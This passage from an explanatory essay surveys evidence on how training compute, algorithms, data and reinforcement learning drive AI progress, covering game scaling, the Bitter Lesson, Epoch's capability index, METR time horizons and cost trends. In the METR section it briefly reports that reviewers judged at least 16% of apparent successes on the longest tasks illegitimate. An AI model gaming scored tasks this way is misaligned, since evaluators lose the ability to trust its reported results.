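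At that slope, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute leads by 150 points and should score about 70%. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a much simpler game, in which players draw random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that game exactly two thirds of the time, though for now Jones treats the match as a happy coincidence.

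He also varied how much the agents searched during play. On the largest board, an agent trained with ten times more compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much compute during the game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

These experiments show that more compute causes better play in small games with exact rules. The largest Hex runs used about 10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet, and all of the games are far less varied than written language.

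### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also looked at three fields of practical importance. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance explained by a line fitted to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
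| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33 °F less | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

Weather forecasting is the best documented of the three. The average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the weather agency's computing power grew 48% a year, or about 50 million-fold over the period. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, that growth corresponds to 2.6 of the 2.8 degrees of improvement. The gains required so much computing power because forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block gives eight times as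 many to calculate.

The evidence on proteins and oil is thinner. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found computing figures for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because they lacked data or doubted its quality.

As with chess, most of this computing went into running models, in this case physical simulations. A change of method can also bring gains that nobody could have predicted from the historical relationship between supercomputers and forecast errors. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on four decades of weather records. It beat Europe's leading physical model on about 90% of the measures tested and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

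### Image recognition

The ImageNet competition tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if the right one was missing. AlexNet made errors on 18.2% of the photographs in 2012. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reduced this to 4.5% with a 152-layer network, described in "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition".

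Their network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image and trained on up to 600,000 batches of 256 images. Counting two operations per step and tripling the result to include the backward pass gives about 10^19 FLOP, 22 times the compute of AlexNet. So errors fell as compute rose, consistent with the popular chart.

However, He and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the same network, which makes it possible to estimate compute's contribution. The 50-layer version needed a third of the compute and had an error rate of 5.25%, so tripling the compute cut errors by about 15%. At that rate, 22 times AlexNet's compute would have lowered its error rate only to about 12%. Most of the remaining improvement must have come from better design. This estimate is rough and probably understates compute's contribution, since errors become harder to remove as fewer remain. But VGG, a 2014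 network from Oxford, also suggests that design mattered a lot. It needed more computation per image than the 152-layer network but had an error rate of about 7%.

Google researchers ran a larger controlled test in "Scaling Vision Transformers" (2021), using image models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters. Errors followed a power law in compute over part of the range, then levelled off for the largest models.

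### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on cases like these in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's argument depends on how long a research project lasts. Computing power hardly changes over a few years, so researchers get the quickest results by building in what they know about the problem. But computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper over two decades, and a method that can use the extra computation then overtakes one that depends on its designers' knowledge. Building in that knowledge may even make the program harder to scale up. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with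 more computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson" (2019), that AI still relied on human knowledge, only supplied in different ways. People had chosen and labelled the photographs in ImageNet. They had also designed image networks to use convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately on the left and on the right.

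Later evidence on convolution favours Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers took transformers with almost no built-in knowledge of how pictures work and trained them on images. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs but better with up to 300 million, so the convolutional networks' built-in knowledge had been making up for a shortage of data.

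That result also supports an objection from Max Welling, another machine-learning researcher. In "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" (2019), he pointed out that many fields have little data and that more computing doesn't create it. Go is an exception because its rules are exact, so a program can generate as many practice games as the hardware allows. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease can't get more by buying chips. A defender of Sutton could answer that models trained on huge general datasets now need few examples of a new task, but this is an argument for more data as much as for more compute.

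Sutton also chose his examples after the winners were known, and general methods that used a lot of computing and failed are easily forgotten. Even Deep Blue depended partly on its designers' knowledge of chess. The essay has held up well as advice on which kind of method to pursue in the long run. But it doesn't quantify the relationship between compute and ability, so it can't be used to predict how much better a system with ten times the compute will be.

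### The Epoch Capabilities Index

General-purpose models have no equivalent of a chess rating. Within a few years of an individual benchmark's release, the best models score close to 100%, and the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

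The calculation starts with a table of models and benchmarks in which many scores are missing. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, and 72% on one with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.21.

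A fitting program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. A benchmark that strong models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that does well on difficult benchmarks gets a high capability. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

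The ECI's fit does not use training compute or release dates, so the index is suitable for testing whether ability follows compute. However, faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune a model to particular tests, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty halfway between their scores, Claude Fable 5.2 would be expected to score 63% and GPT-6 Astra 37%. With a slope of 0.08, the expected scores would be 55% and 45%.

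Each new result changes the fit, so a model's score can move without anyone retesting it. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. A gap of one or two points between models therefore means little if the scores come from different versions of the index.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate among non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

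### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon, a unit that is easier to picture. Its researchers proposed the unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time for each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Success rates can vary widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion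 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks of about its own horizon, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
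| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from the set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, and the last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

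The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR had too few difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new set, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

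The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress just after GPT-4 look faster than it was, but it can't explain the rapid growth since, because nearly all of that has been on longer tasks.

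A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR measured the best public models in early 2026 at task lengths of about 12 hours for 50% success, but only an hour and a half for 80%. On the longest tasks, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

Everyday work is less tidy than scored tasks, and models appear to do worse on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons implied by benchmarks with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results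 useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard for an employee.

The ECI and the time horizon agree with each other. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. But both measures rely mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. If progress has been faster on these tasks than on others, both measures will overstate the general trend.

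### Separating compute from everything else

Since 2012, AI developers have had more compute, data, money and researchers almost every year, as well as better methods. Ability would correlate closely with any of these, and probably also with things that don't cause it, such as the number of job advertisements for AI engineers.

Statistics alone can't separate the effects of trends that rise together, as the oil figures show. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, while the exhaustion of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between about 1999 and 2020. These estimates imply that more computing raised the success rate by 228 points and the loss of easy sites lowered it by 294, although a success rate can't change by more than 100. Neither estimate is very reliable, because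 both effects are implausibly large and they nearly cancel.

The chess estimate has a related problem. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and leave 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Yet they also cite a study in which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov. Because faster computers and better programs arrived together, the 88% includes some of the improvement that came from better programs.

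Thompson and colleagues base their case for cause and effect on tests that engineers run before buying hardware, rather than on the correlations. For instance, a weather agency that needs its forecast in an hour can let the calculation run for two hours to see whether the result is better. Such tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't measure how much of the historical improvement came from computing.

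Model families provide the best evidence on language models, because one developer trains them in nearly the same way at several sizes. Meta trained each of the four Llama 2 models of 2023 on 2 trillion tokens. The table gives their compute by the 6ND rule and their scores on MMLU, where guessing would earn 25%.

| Llama 2 model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% |
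| 13 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% |
| 34 billion | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% |
| 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% |

Using ten times the compute raised the score by about 24 percentage points, with the data and methods nearly unchanged. Much besides compute had also changed since GPT-3 was released in 2020. GPT-3 took nearly four times as much compute to train as the smallest Llama 2 model but scored slightly lower, at 43.9%.

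Even comparing models within a family doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of training compute. The largest Llama 2 model also performs ten times as many operations per token as the smallest, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation it does when answering. In Hex, Jones could separate the effects of training compute and compute used during play because he varied them independently.

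If training compute were the main influence on the ECI, the index should have risen faster only when compute grew faster. With compute growing 5× a year, a gain of 6 points a year equals about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would have required training compute to grow about 43-fold every year, but the compute used in the largest known run only doubled in the 14 months before GPT-6 Astra. The time horizon has also grown faster than compute. GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times the compute of GPT-4 and has a horizon roughly 700 times as long, though METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

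Something other than larger training runs must therefore explain most of the acceleration since 2024. Reasoning training is the obvious candidate, given the timing. AI's help with research may be another cause. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that this help probably drove much of the gain, though the cause remains uncertain (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

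## How much progress came from better algorithms?

According to published estimates, roughly 40–60% of the progress in language models came from better algorithms and data, and the rest came from more compute. Experiments from 2025 suggest that these aren't separate causes, although the split assumes they are. In those experiments, the most valuable new methods saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

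### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a score that took 10^24 FLOP in 2023 takes 10^23 FLOP in 2025, the requirement has fallen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year. Despite the name, most estimates also include gains from better training data.

Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some base year:

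effective compute = physical training compute × gain in efficiency since the base year

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 3 each year while physical compute grows by a factor of 5. Effective compute then grows 15× a year. After four years, a developer has 625 times the physical compute and needs 1/81 as much for the same result, so effective compute has grown about 51,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for 41% of that growth (log 3 divided by log 15).

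Multiplying the two rates only makes sense if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. On a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute, each improvement would then move the line left without changing its slope.

### How fast has efficiency improved?

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a performance target and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year.

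Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results, with separate terms for compute, data and algorithms. They found that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They divided the credit among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. The order matters because the benefit of a larger training run depends on which algorithms the developer already has. By this measure, algorithms were about as important as compute.

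The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and the Penn Treebank, two standard text datasets, to fit a scaling law in which training becomes more efficient over time. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total efficiency gain at 22,000-fold and the growth in physical compute at seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical compute therefore supplied about three fifths of the growth in effective compute.

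Prediction error on Wikipedia articles is a narrow target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates progress from its combined index instead, using the formula

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The average was 0.168, so five times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of ability. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress 6× a year. The two gains add up to 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 that the researchers observed at the frontier, and better methods supply slightly more than half.

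The estimated rate of progress from better methods depends heavily on k, which measures how much a model family gains from compute. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The estimate is higher when a family gains less from compute, because more of the overall progress is then attributed to better methods.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) collects these and other estimates, including 3× a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and 20× from Scher (2025). Ho's best guess, which tries to include training after the main run, is 10× a year.

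| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet results | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark index | 6× | 1× to 50× |
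| Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are wide because few models have both a reliable compute figure and scores on a long-lived test. With so few models to compare, tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

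Ho and colleagues' statistical models assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho agrees, and writes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's. He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because simple comparisons give similar results. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies progress of 2–5× a year.

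### Methods that pay off at scale

If efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. But the two networks have broadly similar designs, and the Epoch AI essay calls a million-fold gain from the changes between them "crazy".

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by replacing the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with older versions, such as an earlier way of encoding word order or updating the parameters. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency of 21.7 times the LSTM's, but the measured figure was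 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Adding generous estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened.

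The effect follows from the power laws. Suppose the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/C^p with the old method and 1/C^q with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the old method would need to match the new one:

efficiency gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 40% larger than p, the gain grows 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that saves a factor of 8 in compute at 10^16 FLOP would then save a factor of about 2,000 at 10^22 FLOP, even if no one improved it.

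Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold efficiency gain, the switch to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data adds 3.7-fold, and everything else adds 2.6-fold. The total is 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. Both switches matter more in larger runs, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in ten years.

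If this is right, a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a stated starting point. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of 2, which is a growth rate of zero.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in either slope would change them greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Ho and colleagues' total is still 6.5 times as large as the reconstruction. Even so, the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested,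 which is hard to reconcile with a single efficiency multiplier for runs of every size.

Scale-dependent methods also favour developers with large budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that a leading company may keep its innovations secret, so one lab can progress faster than the published literature.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Much of the measured progress may have come from changes in the training text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes such questions.

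In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

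Making both changes at once improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Here too, the separate gains can't simply be multiplied, since 12.0 × 3.7 would give a 44-fold improvement. The annual rate is also about half that found by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han give several reasons for the difference, including that their runs were too small to benefit from innovations that matter at scale. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which can also learn from mediocre text.

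The choice of test matters even more for data than for algorithms. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse in the experiment than the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of its specialised material helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might have done better than the web pages on a test of legal knowledge.

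### Distillation and later training

A developer can also save compute by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of training compute normally leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like better software. Distillation explains some of the fast progress among small models, but it can't explain all of it, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models from its estimate of 6× a year. Distillation is also less useful for building models more capable than any that exist, since there may be no stronger teacher to learn from.

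Gains after pre-training are the hardest to measure. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. The methods have probably improved since then. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning has become substantially more compute-efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use at this stage, so nobody outside the labs can calculate an annual rate of improvement. Anyone who estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores and pre-training compute will attribute all of these gains to better algorithms, including any that came from using more compute for reinforcement learning.

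### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

By most estimates, the price of using AI of a given ability has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year.

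In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that such price declines slow over time, from 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

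This is the price of running a model, which can fall even if training compute doesn't. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. Epoch AI's figure for the growth in chip performance per dollar is 1.49× a year, and dividing the 13× by this leaves about 8.7× for other causes. Competition also reduces profit margins, and investors may be subsidising prices.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with 96 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, about 10^24 FLOP, has the same loss as one with half as many parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes about a quarter more compute to train but costs roughly half as much per token to run. Switching to it would therefore look like progress on a chart of prices but a step backward on a chart of training compute.

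In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5–10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware, and divided out the improvement in chips. This left a fall of about 3× a year. The similarity to Ho and colleagues' figure is probably a coincidence, since theirs concerns training models and this one concerns running them.

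Buyers haven't necessarily paid less. The same study found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3–18× a year, as models got larger and reasoned for longer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed posted prices for 3,208 models, most of which were presumably not the cheapest way to reach their scores. Quality-adjusted prices fell by only about 2.1× a year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

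### Would progress continue if compute stopped growing?

If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, ability would keep rising after training runs stopped growing, but more slowly. Effective compute in the earlier example would grow 3× a year instead of 15×. By the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at constant compute, a little over half the observed rate. But the formula behind that estimate leaves out gains that depend on scale, so it assumes much of what is in dispute.

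Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a much lower estimate. Someone whose compute never grew would have gained only the 2.6-fold improvement from scale-independent methods, or 9% a year over 11 years. This figure excludes better data and later training. Patel and Han actually held compute fixed and included data, and their estimate of 1.57× a year is perhaps the best direct evidence, although it comes from very small runs.

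*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms, even one produced by AI systems doing AI research, would not raise ability until training runs grew. The paper also offers a less pessimistic explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If runs stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work better at a fixed size, and past data would be a poor guide to how many they would find.

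A separate dispute concerns how much compute researchers need to make discoveries. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method that improves faster with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to work other than GPT-4.5, which fits the view that discoveries need a lot of compute. This shows that the company found experiments worth paying for, but not how much slower progress would have been with half as many.

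But the transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' account, came from a small experiment. The original model trained on just eight chips and worked well enough to attract attention, though its full value emerged only in much larger runs. Better data may be even easier to find with little compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that researchers can find by training models on different versions and comparing the results.

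The ECI has kept climbing quickly while the largest training runs have grown slowly, which is evidence against the strongest claim, that ability can't rise without larger runs. Anson Ho thinks that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Recent history is much weaker evidence about whether progress depends on more compute for experiments. The labs that made the most progress had more research compute every year, so their record doesn't show how they would have done without the increase.

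## Does training compute still describe what goes into a model?

Training compute now leaves out much more of what goes into a model than it did in 2023. The developer of a reasoning model uses compute for pre-training, for reinforcement learning (RL) and again each time the model answers a question. The old charts mainly count pre-training because the other uses were small until 2024.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and answers

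In a typical RL step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. A program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average for that problem. If the answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it. The model has to write each token before learning from it, so a token of RL takes about a third more compute than a token of pre-training.

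Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model far less information per FLOP than pre-training does. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while in RL the model may write 12,000 tokens of reasoning and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the difference is more than a factor of 10,000.

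Reasoning also increases the compute needed to answer users' questions, by making the answers much longer. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, would have to generate 100 billion answers of 500 tokens each before inference used as much compute as training. At 15,000 tokens per answer, about 3 billion answers would be enough, or roughly three for each of OpenAI's billion or so users.

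Reinforcement learning (RL) at first used little compute relative to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute, for RL on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. OpenAI raised RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that RL for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as its pre-training.

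| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the row before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |

A hundredfold increase in RL compute, from the first row to the third, only doubles the total, and a doubling is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart with uncertain estimates.

### Longer training and longer thinking

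When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against the compute used for each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads each axis as covering a factor of about 100. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both charts, about twice as steeply with compute per answer. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this reading, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times.

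RL compute and inference compute are complementary, since RL teaches a model to use long reasoning. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to their longer reasoning. In one example it was about 30 times as long, so getting the best scores meant paying for about 30 times as much inference, while RL had added about 1% to the cost of training.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on tasks it hadn't trained on. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Having several agents work on a problem in parallel gave better results than having a single agent think for longer, with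 a similar wait, so the time a user waits is a poor guide to the compute behind an answer.

### A saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to make RL as predictable as pre-training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on a curve:

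R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

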